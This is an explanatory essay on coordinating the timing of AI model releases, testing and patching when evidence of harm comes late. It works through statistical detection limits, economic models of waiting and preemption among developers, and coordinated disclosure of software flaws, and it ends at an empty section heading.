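# Coordinating the timing of AI releases when feedback comes late

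## Who decides when, and why the evidence comes late

A company that has trained a new AI model must decide who can use it and when. Governments decide when to test the model and when new rules take effect. Hospitals, banks and software firms decide when to adopt it, and when to repair or restrict their own systems because of what it can do. Each decision changes what the other organizations should do, and much of the evidence that would settle these decisions arrives only after someone has had to act. Drug regulators and software vendors have faced versions of this problem for decades. The problem is newer for AI, and there is less time between decisions.

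### Three actors and their dates

A developer is a company that trains a model and decides who may use it and when. Its hardest timing decisions concern frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. A regulator tests models or sets rules for them, and decides when. A deployer is an organisation that puts a model or software update into use, or that must patch or restrict its own systems because of one. A hospital that has never bought an AI product counts as a deployer if a new model makes its booking system easier to attack.

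Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and a hospital has an old booking system. The hospital could shut off remote logins before the model is released, but it would lose appointments, so it wants a firm date first. The developer won't set a date until the government's testers have finished. The testers can spend three weeks trying the model on known flaws, but they can't learn how criminals would use it until people outside the company have it. Some of the evidence the developer is waiting for will therefore arrive only after release, and the hospital still has no date. If a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, the hospital will need protection earlier than any of them planned.

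The hospital is in the weakest position because defending takes more steps than attacking, as *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains. An attacker has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, and strike. Defenders have to find the same flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait while thousands of organisations install it. If both sides get a helpful model on the same day, the attacker has less left to do. Any head start for the defenders therefore depends on the developer's release schedule, which the defenders don't control. The paper also points out that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover whether to deploy a dangerous model but give little guidance on when to deploy it or who should get it first.

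A few terms describe how a developer or regulator can control timing. Staged release means giving access in steps, to more people or to stronger versions, with time between the steps to look for problems. OpenAI used the term in 2019 when it published its language model GPT-2 in successively larger sizes. Most leading models now run on the developer's own computers, and the steps more often add users or features. An access window is the period in which chosen parties, such as defenders or government testers, can use a model that others cannot.

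A waiting period is a fixed minimum time between two steps, such as thirty days between the first thousand users and the next ten thousand, and it applies whatever the evidence shows. At a checkpoint, work stops until a stated condition is met, for instance that outside testers can no longer reproduce a fault they found. Several actors share a checkpoint when they accept the same condition. A waiting period can run out without anyone having looked for problems. A checkpoint avoids this if its condition requires a positive finding, like the testers' result, but a condition such as "no reports of serious harm" is met automatically until reports arrive.

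### Three sources of delay

Feedback is delayed when information about the outcome of a decision arrives after the next decision is due. The total delay is the sum of three parts.

The harm takes time to occur. Someone who stops a treatment on a chatbot's advice may fall ill months later. Then somebody has to notice the harm and connect it with its cause. The patient's doctor has no particular reason to ask about chatbots, and an intruder in a computer network may go unnoticed for weeks. Finally, whoever notices must report it to someone who can act, which may mean waiting for lawyers or finding out whom to tell.

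An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how late evidence interacts with a release schedule. A developer starts with 10,000 users and increases that number tenfold every 30 days. A certain harm takes 90 days to occur, 20 more for anyone to recognise it, and 15 more to be reported to the developer. The first report arrives on day 125. By then the developer has expanded access four times, on days 30, 60, 90 and 120, and 100 million people have the model. If the harm affects 1 user in 10,000, about ten people have suffered it so far and nearly 10,000 more will. Switching the model off on day 125 would prevent those later cases only if the harm depends on continued use.

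Better monitoring shortens the time to notice, and a legal duty to report shortens the last step, but neither affects the 90 days. The only options for dealing with those are a longer stage, a slower expansion, or an earlier sign that predicts the harm reliably enough to act on.

### What a stage can detect

Even without any delay, a small stage can miss a rare harm by luck. If a harm strikes each user independently with probability $p$, the chance that a stage of $n$ users shows at least one case is

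$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users, the chance of seeing at least one case in a stage of 10,000 users is about 63%, so more than a third of such stages would show no cases. If the harm takes 90 days to appear and the stage lasts 30, the chance is zero, even with a million users.

Under-reporting has the same effect as a smaller stage. If the harm is immediate but only one case in ten reaches the developer, 10,000 users provide only as much evidence as 1,000 would with full reporting, and the 63% falls to about 10%.

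A developer can use the same formula to work out how high the rate could be despite a clean record. Suppose no cases have appeared among $n$ users. At the usual 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with that record is the $p$ that would give it only a 5% chance, so $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is very nearly $-3$, taking logarithms gives $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

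| Users in the stage | Chance of at least one case, if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Highest rate a clean record still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 3 in 100,000 |

Even if a release stage with 10,000 users shows no harm, the true rate of harm could still be 3 in 10,000. Among 100 million users, that would be 30,000 people. This is tolerable if the harm is a wrong restaurant booking, but plainly not if it is a suicide or a hospital shutdown.

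The limits in the table are also too optimistic, because they hold only if the harm appears and somebody reports it before the stage ends. A 30-day stage sets no upper limit on the rate of a harm that takes 90 days to come to light. The limits also hold only if the first users resemble the later ones, and they often don't, because developers tend to begin with partners they trust. A developer can learn a good deal from an access window for defenders about whether the model finds flaws, but very little about what criminals will do with it. Some harms also exist only at scale. For example, ten million users might overwhelm the volunteers who maintain a piece of free software with machine-written bug reports, but a thousand careful users won't.

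### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is hard. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes the book as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

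Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, much of which is about ways out of it. He recommended that decision-makers prefer technologies whose errors they can easily find and correct (he called this corrigibility), keep several options open, and avoid dependence on a few large units. Some of this advice applies quite directly to AI. A developer can quickly withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't get them back from everyone who has downloaded them. A deployer that keeps its old procedure running alongside the new model can return to it, but if it has dismissed the staff who knew that procedure, it will resist withdrawing the model whatever the evidence.

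*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that forty years of experience refute the fatalistic version of the dilemma. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started to clean them up, and then the controls largely caught up. This worked because the pollutants were familiar even though the cars were new, so regulators knew what to measure. The ways a system can fail are much harder to predict in civil aviation and nuclear power, but control was easier because the risk sits in a limited number of facilities or standard designs, competent organisations run them, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. The article treats letting controls lag and catch up as a success only where the damage doesn't become sudden or irreversible in the meantime.

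The article's hard cases include risks that depend on how people behave in response to an innovation, and technologies with diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. A general-purpose AI model fits both descriptions, so the comparison with car exhaust offers little reassurance. Control seems somewhat easier, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a regulator can find them all, but that advantage shrinks as other developers catch up.

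### Partial success

When a safeguard fails visibly, people at least know to try something else. Partial success is harder to learn from, because the safeguard works for some actors or some harms and leaves the rest exposed, yet looks like a success. With releases and repairs, partial success takes three forms.

A vendor records a flaw as closed on the day it ships the patch, but customers who don't install the patch remain unprotected. They can end up worse off than before because, as Landolt and colleagues describe, attackers compare the patched program with the unpatched one and use the differences to find the flaw.

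Suppose a release stage ends without incident because slow harms have not yet appeared. The developer truthfully reports 10,000 users and no serious cases, and moves on to the next stage. Readers cannot tell from the report whether the model is safe or its first victims will fall ill in two months. If the next stage is also clean for the same reason, the longer record makes the case for slowing down look weaker.

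Some developers may also hold back a dangerous capability while others release it. Those that hold back can say with justification that their models have harmed nobody, but people who want the capability get it elsewhere. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index, a research organisation's combination of more than 50 benchmarks into a single score per model, gives a rough idea of how long one company's restraint might keep a capability from the public. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scores 150.5. Kimi K2.6, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026 for anyone to download, scores 151.4. The margins of error overlap almost entirely, so the two are best treated as equals. On this measure, if OpenAI had never released GPT-5 Pro, the public would still have had a comparable model about six months later, and no company could have withdrawn it. An overall score is a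 poor guide to any particular dangerous skill, and the gap could be longer or shorter for those.

Restraint by one developer may still be worthwhile. Six months is enough time to fix a lot of software, if the people who must fix it know they have that long and use the time.

### Seven weeks and 63 days

Epoch AI counts 17 models that led its index between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no later model has led for 100.

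A common figure for repair time is 63 days, from the *Vulnerability Statistics Report 2025* (2025) by Edgescan, a security-testing company. The report measures the average time from detecting a flaw to confirming that the customer has fixed it. The figure is the 2024 average for the software sector, the fastest of 14 industries. Construction, the slowest, averaged 104 days.

These figures suggest that even in a fast industry, an average repair takes two weeks longer than the median leading model stays in the lead. A deployer that starts the repair when a model is released is still working on it when the next one arrives.

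Both sides of this comparison are rougher than they look. Epoch AI counts any gain in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Counting only statistically significant gains would lengthen several of the leads moderately. The new leader can also come from the same company as the old one, as when OpenAI's o1 took the top place from o1-mini. This matters to anyone using the seven weeks to measure competitive pressure, but not to a hospital, which has to worry about the strongest model whoever made it.

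The repair figure has moved as well. Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026), which covers 2025, puts the software sector at 53 days and construction at 123, so the fastest industry got faster and the slowest got slower. Repair times are shorter but rising in the annual study of data breaches by Verizon, the American telecoms company. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the study's median time to patch grew by 11 days in a year. It had been 32 days, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026), so it is now 43. Medians are usually lower than means in data like these, because a few very slow repairs pull the mean up. The median time to patch is slightly shorter than the median turnover time of leading models.

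The figures do support the conclusion that the two speeds are of the same order. A typical deployer completes roughly one round of repairs per leading model, with little slack if a round gets bigger, and rounds are getting bigger. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations in June 2026, over 3.5 times the record from before Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding such flaws.

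An average also hides the late repairs, which matter most to an attacker. In their calculations, Landolt and colleagues use the 63 days by assuming that a patch spreads evenly and reaches every machine after nine weeks. This makes defenders look faster than they are, because the average machine would then have its patch after four and a half weeks. If the average is actually nine weeks, many machines take longer than nine weeks, and some take much longer. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed, since they have no repair time. Among Edgescan's customers with more than 1,000 employees, 37% of the flaws found over twelve months were still open.

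## Models of waiting for others and of rushing ahead of them

A hospital may put off installing a new model until another hospital has tried it, while the model's developer may release it sooner than the developer would like because a rival might release first. Economists model both situations as decisions with uncertain outcomes, and ask how the best time to act changes when others face the same decision.

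### One developer with no rivals

Suppose a single developer can release a model now or wait one period, say a month. The developer can't undo the release, which brings a benefit $B$ with probability $p$ and otherwise a harm $H$. If the developer waits, it gets conclusive news and releases only if the news is good. A benefit one period later counts $d$ times as much, where the discount factor $d$ is a little below 1.

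Releasing now is worth $pB-(1-p)H$ on average, and waiting is worth $dpB$. Waiting is therefore better when

$$(1-p)H > (1-d)\,pB.$$

The left side is the expected harm the news lets the developer avoid. The right side is what the developer loses by getting the benefit late.

With $p=0.9$, $B=10$, $H=50$ and $d=0.95$, releasing now is worth $9-5=4$ and waiting one period is worth $0.95\times 9=8.55$. The developer should therefore wait, even though the release will probably go well and has a positive expected value. Waiting would still be better if the news took 15 periods to arrive. At 16 periods the value of waiting falls to 3.96, and releasing without the news becomes slightly better.

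The difference between 8.55 and 4 is an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, introduced the idea in 1974 for irreversible decisions such as building on wild land. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended it to business investment in a 1994 book, following Pindyck's survey *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1991). The usual rule is that a project should go ahead if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, but this rule fails when the project is irreversible and can be postponed.

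Waiting can be better even when a release is partly reversible. If the developer can withdraw the model after one period, so that only a share $s$ of the harm occurs, waiting is still better when $5s>0.45$, or $s>0.09$. Withdrawal would have to prevent more than 91% of the harm to justify releasing at once. A hosted model that gives visibly wrong answers might meet that condition, but published weights wouldn't.

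Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, applies this approach to the release schedules of AI companies. The firm in the model can make either a cheap patch that is easy to reverse or a costlier change of architecture that is mostly irreversible. It patches often and rarely changes the architecture. It also controls how often it publishes results about performance and safety. Buhai predicts that it will go quiet just before a major release, which would leave outsiders with the least new information when they have the most to decide. This prediction has not yet been tested, but Buhai proposes checking it against release notes and evaluation reports.

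### Waiting for someone else to go first

In the example so far, the news arrives by itself. With AI it often arrives only because somebody has released a model.

Suppose two developers have similar models, with the same numbers as before. If one releases, both learn in the next period whether such models are harmful. Going first is worth 4 and going second is worth 8.55, so each would prefer the other to go first. If neither releases, neither learns anything. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of research on how people learn from one another's choices, gives the general reason to expect too much delay: whoever acts early informs everyone else but isn't rewarded for informing them.

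There is one equilibrium in which both developers behave alike. Each releases with a probability $q$ in every period, and $q$ is just high enough to make the other indifferent between releasing and waiting. A developer that waits gets 8.55 if the other one releases. Otherwise it is back in the same position a period later, which is worth $0.95\times 4=3.8$. Indifference therefore requires

$$4 = 8.55\,q + 3.8\,(1-q),$$

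which gives $q\approx 4.2\%$. The chance that at least one of them releases in a given period is about 8%, so the first release takes about 12 periods on average.

Each developer's expected payoff is 4, the same as it would get by releasing on the first day without feedback. The losses from delay cancel everything that either could gain by learning from the other. If they drew lots and the loser released immediately, their combined payoff would be 12.55 instead of 8.

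If the release is somewhat riskier, with $p=0.8$, going first is worth $-2$ and going second is worth 7.6. Neither developer will ever go first, although together they would gain 5.6 if one of them did.

*Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) is the classic analysis of such a waiting game. Its firms learn slightly differently, from how many others invest, and don't have to see how the investments turn out. This is possible because only some firms have an investment opportunity, each knows only about its own, and the more firms have one, the better the investment is likely to be. The indifference condition has the same form as above, so in equilibrium firms again earn only what they would have earned if nobody could observe anybody else, as Ohio State University lecture notes on the paper confirm.

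Chamley and Gale found that beyond some point, extra players only add to the number who delay. In the release example, extra developers lengthen the wait for the first release, because each becomes less willing to go first when many others might. Slower news shortens that wait.

| Developers | Periods until a release shows its result | Chance that a given developer releases in a period | Average wait for the first release |
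|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.2% | 12 periods |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5% | 21 periods |
| 2 | 10 | 13% | 4 periods |
| 2 | 16 | 100% | none |

The last two rows matter for AI, where evidence of harm comes late. If the result of a rival's release takes ten periods to appear, developers gain less by waiting for it, so the first release comes sooner. At 16 periods, both developers release at once. Delayed feedback can therefore end a standoff, but in the worst way, because neither developer learns anything from the other. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) model races between firms whose research produces outcomes only after a lag, and they call such lags "largely overlooked" in microeconomics.

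In Chamley and Gale's model with many firms, a period of very little investment ends abruptly in either a surge or a collapse. Once a noticeable fraction has invested, the rest know nearly everything and act together. If few invest early, the others take this as a bad sign and may permanently give up on a good project. According to the lecture notes, when firms are numerous and very patient, they almost never invest in a bad project but still sometimes abandon a good one.

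The related field of strategic experimentation studies actors who can try something repeatedly and learn a little each time. Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps published its standard model in 2005. Each player chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may or may not be worth having, and everyone sees all the results. Players experiment too little because they would rather learn from each other's trials. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) shows how the best joint policy differs from what a lone player would do. A lone player keeps trying the risky option until its belief that the option is good falls below a cut-off. A planner directing two players has them take turns, which fits twice as many trials into the same time. The planner therefore acts like one player with a discount factor of $\sqrt{d}$ rather than $d$ (about 0.975 when $d=0.95$), so it is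 more patient and gives up later.

How people respond to a lack of news depends on what kind of news the trials produce. *Balanced Social Learning* (2026) contrasts the "breakthroughs" in a model by Keller, Rady and Cripps, which prove that an option is good, with the "breakdowns" in a later model by Keller and Rady, which reveal that it is bad. People waiting for a breakthrough grow more pessimistic when none comes and eventually stop, whereas people watching for a breakdown grow more confident and carry on. AI releases mostly resemble the second case, since developers watch for signs of harm, but their early confidence is unfounded when the harm is slow to appear.

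If the actors can agree on who goes first, much of the problem disappears. Kirpalani and Madsen (2023), in *Strategic investment evaluation*, study two firms that decide both how quickly to investigate a project and when to invest. Their model has several equilibria, and in the one with the highest total payoff, the two firms follow different strategies. In practice, it is hard to get someone to accept the worse role, since drawing lots works only if the loser keeps its word.

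### Rushing ahead of a rival

So far, being first has had no advantage of its own. If it brings customers, the incentive to wait can become an incentive to rush. Preemption means acting earlier than one would like because a rival may act first.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed the race to adopt first between two firms. Suppose that both plan to adopt a technology at the date that would suit a firm with no rivals, and that adopting first at that date is more profitable than following. Either firm would then gain by moving slightly earlier, but the other can foresee this and move earlier still. The planned date of first adoption keeps moving earlier until leading is no more profitable than following.

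*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies this argument to AI developers. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi describes it as preliminary and incomplete. In the paper, an AI model's quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first firm to release gets a fixed share of the market, however much better its rival's later product is. A firm's payoff is its model's quality multiplied by its market share, discounted back to the start.

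In Qi's worked example quality is $1-e^{-t}$. With a discount rate of 0.1 per period, a firm without rivals would release after 2.40 periods, at a quality of 0.91. Now suppose that there are two firms and the first to release gets 60% of the market. A follower has nothing left to fear, so it takes the full 2.40 periods and gets 40% of what a lone firm would earn, which comes to 0.29. The leader's date $t^*$ is the point at which leading is worth the same:

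$$0.6\,e^{-0.1t^*}\left(1-e^{-t^*}\right)=0.29.$$

In the solution, release comes after about 0.72 periods, at a quality of 0.51. Rivalry cuts development time by 70% and quality by more than two-fifths. In Qi's own figures, the first mover gets a 70% share, which brings the release forward to 0.38 periods.

Qi claims that in equilibrium both firms release at $t^*$. The preprint's own payoffs contradict this.

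| Outcome, if the first mover gets 60% | Time of release | Quality | Payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leads | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| The other follows | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Both release early | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Both are bound to wait | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

If both firms release at 0.72, they split the market evenly and each gets 0.24. Either could get 0.29 by holding back and finishing its model, so one firm should lead and the other follow. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (Steg, 2015) reaches the same conclusion for such games in general. When leading and following are worth the same and moving together is worse, each firm leads with probability one half. Qi's first lemma also rules out joint release at any date before the lone firm's release date, because either firm would gain by going slightly earlier.

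The correction undermines one of the preprint's main pieces of evidence. Qi predicts that rival AI models will come out almost simultaneously, and cites four releases in November 2025, by xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Without joint release, Qi's model predicts a gap between a hurried release and a careful one. The November cluster may well reflect competition, but this model doesn't explain it. The main result holds because the first release still comes far too early.

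The last row of the table shows why developers might welcome a binding agreement. If both had to wait until 2.40, each would earn 25% more than in the race. Without such an agreement, either could release just before the other and take 60% of the market at nearly full quality, worth 0.43. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when safety measures lagged. Qi treats this as confirmation that developers give up restraint under competition, but one decision that fits the theory isn't enough to confirm it.

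Fudenberg and Tirole were less pessimistic about joint restraint, finding that both firms adopting late is also an equilibrium if the gains from preempting a rival are small enough. Steg extends this to payoffs that change unpredictably, showing that an advantage to moving first today doesn't force a race if both firms expect a good enough joint outcome later. Restraint is easier when a rival can quickly answer an early move, because the early mover then keeps its advantage only briefly. Qi excludes this possibility by fixing the first mover's share permanently.

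That share also determines whether firms race. In *Better Late than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) let profits depend on the difference in quality between two products. If customers differ enough in how much they care about quality, one firm enters early with a basic product, at the date it would have chosen anyway, and the other enters later with a better one. The later firm earns more, so neither firm rushes. If customers are locked in to the first product, however, the firms race again. Estimating how strong preemption is among AI developers would therefore require knowing how readily their customers switch.

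Two more of Qi's assumptions limit how far the results apply. The first is that only two firms compete. Adding firms has the opposite effect from the one it has in the waiting game. If a third firm joins and the two followers split the remaining 40%, Qi's formula puts the first release at 0.28 instead of 0.72. This calculation ignores the race for second place, which could also matter. The second assumption is that a more developed product is always safer and a perfect one causes no harm. This is reasonable for an assistant that gives wrong medical advice, but a model that finds software flaws becomes more dangerous in the wrong hands as it improves. More development time would help in that case only if the developer spent it on safeguards.

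### A compulsory wait and a frozen model

If developers release too early, the obvious remedy is to make them wait. Qi's most striking result is that this backfires.

The rule requires a firm to announce that its model is finished and then wait a period $\Delta$ before releasing it. Qi assumes that the firm must stop development on the day it announces, because the regulator has to review a fixed version. The market goes to whoever releases first, which is whoever announces first, so firms race to announce. According to Qi, they announce at $t^*-\Delta$ and release at $t^*$, the same day as without the rule, but with a less developed model. In the 60% example, a wait of 0.36 periods would lower quality from 0.51 to 0.30.

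Qi acknowledges that this argument depends on the frozen model. But even with it, the result doesn't follow from the equations in the preprint's appendix. The waiting period postpones both the leader's and the follower's income by $\Delta$. Both payoffs shrink by the same factor, $e^{-r\Delta}$, which cancels when they are set equal. The leader therefore announces at $t^*$, as before, and releases at $t^*+\Delta$. The public gets the same model later, which is a loss if the model does more good than harm and a small gain if it does more harm.

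Qi also writes that quality would certainly rise if firms could keep improving their models during the wait. This holds only if firms can't announce early. A firm that could announce a half-finished model would do so $\Delta$ sooner, keep working, and release on the original date, so the rule would change nothing unless the wait were longer than $t^*$.

So on a corrected reading, a waiting period does less damage than Qi claims, but it also does little good by itself. A legal waiting period helps if someone uses it to test the model and the developer must act on what they find, or if others use it to prepare. Qi acknowledges the first case, remarking that a delay that screens out bad models could do more good than harm. A regulator that freezes the model for testing could let the developer correct a fault and submit the new version. This would keep most of the advantages of a fixed version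 without forcing anyone to release a model with known defects.

Qi prefers a minimum quality standard, since a firm can meet it only by developing the model further. In the preprint's baseline, a lone firm would release at 2.40 periods, and a planner who also counts the harm to society would release not much later, at 2.64. Competing firms release at 0.38, so most of the haste comes from rivalry and little from indifference to harm, though a greater weight on harm would change the balance. A tax equal to the harm delays their release only to 0.78. A standard would work better if someone could measure the relevant quality before release. For slow or rare harms nobody can do that reliably, so the standard would cover only what testers can observe by then.

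### What a planner would do

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), a planner who wants the best result for everyone would usually beta test an algorithm before releasing it widely. The paper compares this planner with a developer who has no rivals. In the first of two periods, each can either release the algorithm to the whole population or test it on a small group. The test reveals the harm to outsiders, and in the second period the planner or developer decides whether to release the algorithm or withdraw it.

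The developer suffers from the harm like any other person but ignores its effect on everyone else. Let $u$ be the benefit, $N$ the population and $\sigma^2$ the uncertainty about the harm. The developer tests only if $\sigma^2>u$, while the planner tests if $\sigma^2>u/(N+1)$. In a population of one million, the developer would accept about a million times as much uncertainty as the planner before testing. Similarly, in the second period the developer keeps selling some algorithms that the planner would withdraw.

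Guerreiro and colleagues use the model to compare regulations. Requiring a regulator's approval isn't enough, because the developer still chooses to build something too novel and too risky. Making the developer pay for all harm works perfectly in the model, but a real company can't pay more than it has. If liability is capped at the developer's revenue, the developer makes the right decision after a test but is too willing to skip the test. Combining capped liability with compulsory testing solves this whenever testing is worthwhile. A planner who is sure to test, and to withdraw the algorithm if necessary, may even prefer a more novel algorithm than the unregulated developer would build.

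The model's weak point is its assumption that testing on even a tiny group of users reveals the harm completely within one period. A real test on a small group can miss rare or slow harms. Guerreiro and colleagues note that they could let the information grow with the number of testers, though this would make the model more complex. They also argue that compulsory testing has little downside because a beta test takes up only a small part of an algorithm's life. That was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now, when a 90-day test would last longer than the seven weeks that the median leading model stays in the lead.

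Two other papers disagree about how quickly society should adopt AI while people are still learning about its harms. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, assumes that society learns about the risks as time passes, and finds that adoption should be gradual and usually speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption. Joshua Gans objects in a 2024 paper that people may discover many harms only by using AI. Slow adoption then also slows learning, and Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if it is reversible.

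Both can be right about different harms. Given time, laboratory tests can reveal whether a model will explain how to make a toxin, so a planner should wait for the results. But they can't show how teenagers will behave after a year with an artificial companion. Somebody has to use it first, and the planner has to keep that group small enough to limit the damage but large enough to be informative. Gans's argument for speed is much weaker if the harm takes a year to appear, because expanding the release in the meantime adds victims without adding information that anyone can use yet.

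Staged release is the practical form of this policy, and Qi explains why competition weakens it. A small first stage is more valuable when harm is more uncertain. But the firm forgoes market share while most customers can't have the product, and it forgoes more when being first is a larger advantage. Competing developers will therefore shorten their stages even if they all know that longer ones would teach them more. A planner can also choose who gets access first, as in Landolt and colleagues' model of timed early access for defenders.

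### The most optimistic developer

Developers may also release too early when nobody is racing for profit. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the reason the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own imperfect estimate of its value, only the most optimistic one needs to think the step worthwhile for it to happen. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly wrong.

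For example, suppose the true value of publishing a model's weights is $-1$ and each developer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly judge publication worthwhile about 16% of the time. With five developers judging independently, the chance that at least one does so is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. Nobody can recall published weights, so the other developers' restraint makes no difference.

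Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should defer to the group to some degree, for instance by sharing their evidence or accepting a vote. If three of the five developers had to agree, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall from 58% to about 3%. Requiring all five to agree would reduce that chance further, but it would also block more publications that are worthwhile. If publication were worth $+1$, at least one developer would block it 58% of the time. These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. Developers who use the same tests and read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote would prevent fewer of them than calculated here.

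### Too late and too early

The waiting game and the race are versions of the same decision, and which one developers face depends on the reward for going first. In the earlier example with two developers, going first was worth 4 and going second 8.55. If the first mover also gains a prize worth less than 4.55, such as new customers, each developer still prefers to go second, and the first release comes too late. If the prize is worth more than 4.55, each prefers to go first. A prize of about 2.3 is enough if it consists of customers taken from the rival, because it then lowers the value of going second by as much as it raises the value of going first.

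The share of the harm that developers pay for matters just as much. If a developer bears only 20% of it and the public bears the rest, going first is worth 8, and the average wait for the first release drops from 12 periods to one and a half. If the developer's share is below 9%, both developers release immediately, and society runs the full risk twice when one release would have provided the same information. In this example, the best outcome is for one developer to release immediately and the other to wait for the result. Making developers pay for all the harm stops the second release from coming too early, but by itself it brings back the long wait for the first. Someone would also have to compensate the first developer for what everyone else learns, or decide who releases first.

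*Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information* models firms that don't know each other's costs. The best time for a firm to invest can fall anywhere between the point where the project breaks even and the date a monopolist would choose, depending on how much the firm fears that a rival will invest first. An AI developer that overestimates its rivals will release too early, even if none of them was close to releasing.

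Deployers usually face different incentives from developers. A hospital that restricts its booking system bears the whole loss of appointments, wins no customers by being first, and can learn from other hospitals if it waits. A developer may gain a lasting market share by being first, while other people bear much of the harm. A developer can therefore release a system too early for the public while hospitals are still waiting for one another to prepare for it.

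## Disclosing software flaws: a deadline shared by finders, vendors and users

Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program can publish it at once, which warns users but also alerts attackers. The finder can instead tell only the vendor (the company or volunteer project that makes the program), but the vendor can then take as long as it likes to fix it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it later, often on a date both sides know in advance.

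### From private report to installed patch

The finder starts by reporting the flaw privately to the vendor. The finder knows the flaw in detail and wants a quick repair, often with public credit, but can't tell whether an attacker has found it too. The vendor wants time, and only the vendor can judge how long a repair will take, so outsiders can hardly dispute its estimate. Users would want a warning, but they don't know there is a flaw to ask about.

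The vendor then writes and tests a patch. A hurried patch may break something else, and the programmers working on it aren't building anything the vendor can sell. If the flaw is in a component, the patch also has to go through the companies that use that component. A phone maker, for example, has to build a chip maker's patch into its own update.

The vendor releases the patch once it is ready, and the finder publishes the technical details the same day or some weeks later. Security staff want those details to judge how urgent the patch is and to check that it works, but attackers want them too.

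Users have to complete the fix by installing the patch themselves. A hospital must test the patch and take its booking system offline for an evening, and it may never have heard of the flaw. The vendor has little reason to check whether anyone installed the patch.

### Why the best deadline lies between immediate publication and secrecy

Google's researchers used to let vendors choose when to disclose a flaw. This policy lasted over a decade, according to Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

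*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) gives the economic reason for a deadline. A vendor pays the full cost of patching quickly but bears only part of the losses when attackers harm its users, so it tends to patch too late. An outside body can keep the flaw secret for a set period and then publish it. The paper's example is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates flaw reports. Publication increases users' losses until a patch exists, and the vendor bears some of those losses, so the prospect of publication makes it patch sooner.

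A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a patch released on day $\tau$ costs the vendor $k/\tau$, so faster patches cost more. Users lose $a$ per day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers may already know it, and $b$ per day once it is public but unpatched. The vendor bears a share $\lambda$ of these losses. If the deadline is day $T$, the vendor chooses $\tau$ to minimise

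$$\frac{k}{\tau}+\lambda\left[a\min(\tau,T)+b\max(\tau-T,0)\right].$$

Let $k=3240$, $a=1$, $b=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$. While the flaw is secret, another day's delay adds 0.1 to the vendor's losses and subtracts $k/\tau^2$ from them. These amounts are equal on day 180, so the vendor patches then if there is no deadline. After publication, another day's delay adds 1 instead, and the amounts are equal on day 57. If the deadline falls between day 57 and day 180, the vendor patches on the deadline.

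| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Users' losses | Cost of the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | day 57 | 569 | 57 | 626 |
| 30 days | day 57 | 299 | 57 | 356 |
| 57 days | day 57 | 57 | 57 | 114 |
| 90 days | day 90 | 90 | 36 | 126 |
| None | day 180 | 180 | 18 | 198 |

The best deadline here is the shortest one the vendor will meet. A deadline set a month too late adds little harm, but one set a month too early triples the total harm because the flaw is then public for 27 days without a patch.

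In the example, every user is safe on the day the patch is released. Arora and colleagues also consider how many users install the patch, which depends on its quality, and find that a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better patch.

### The deadlines in use

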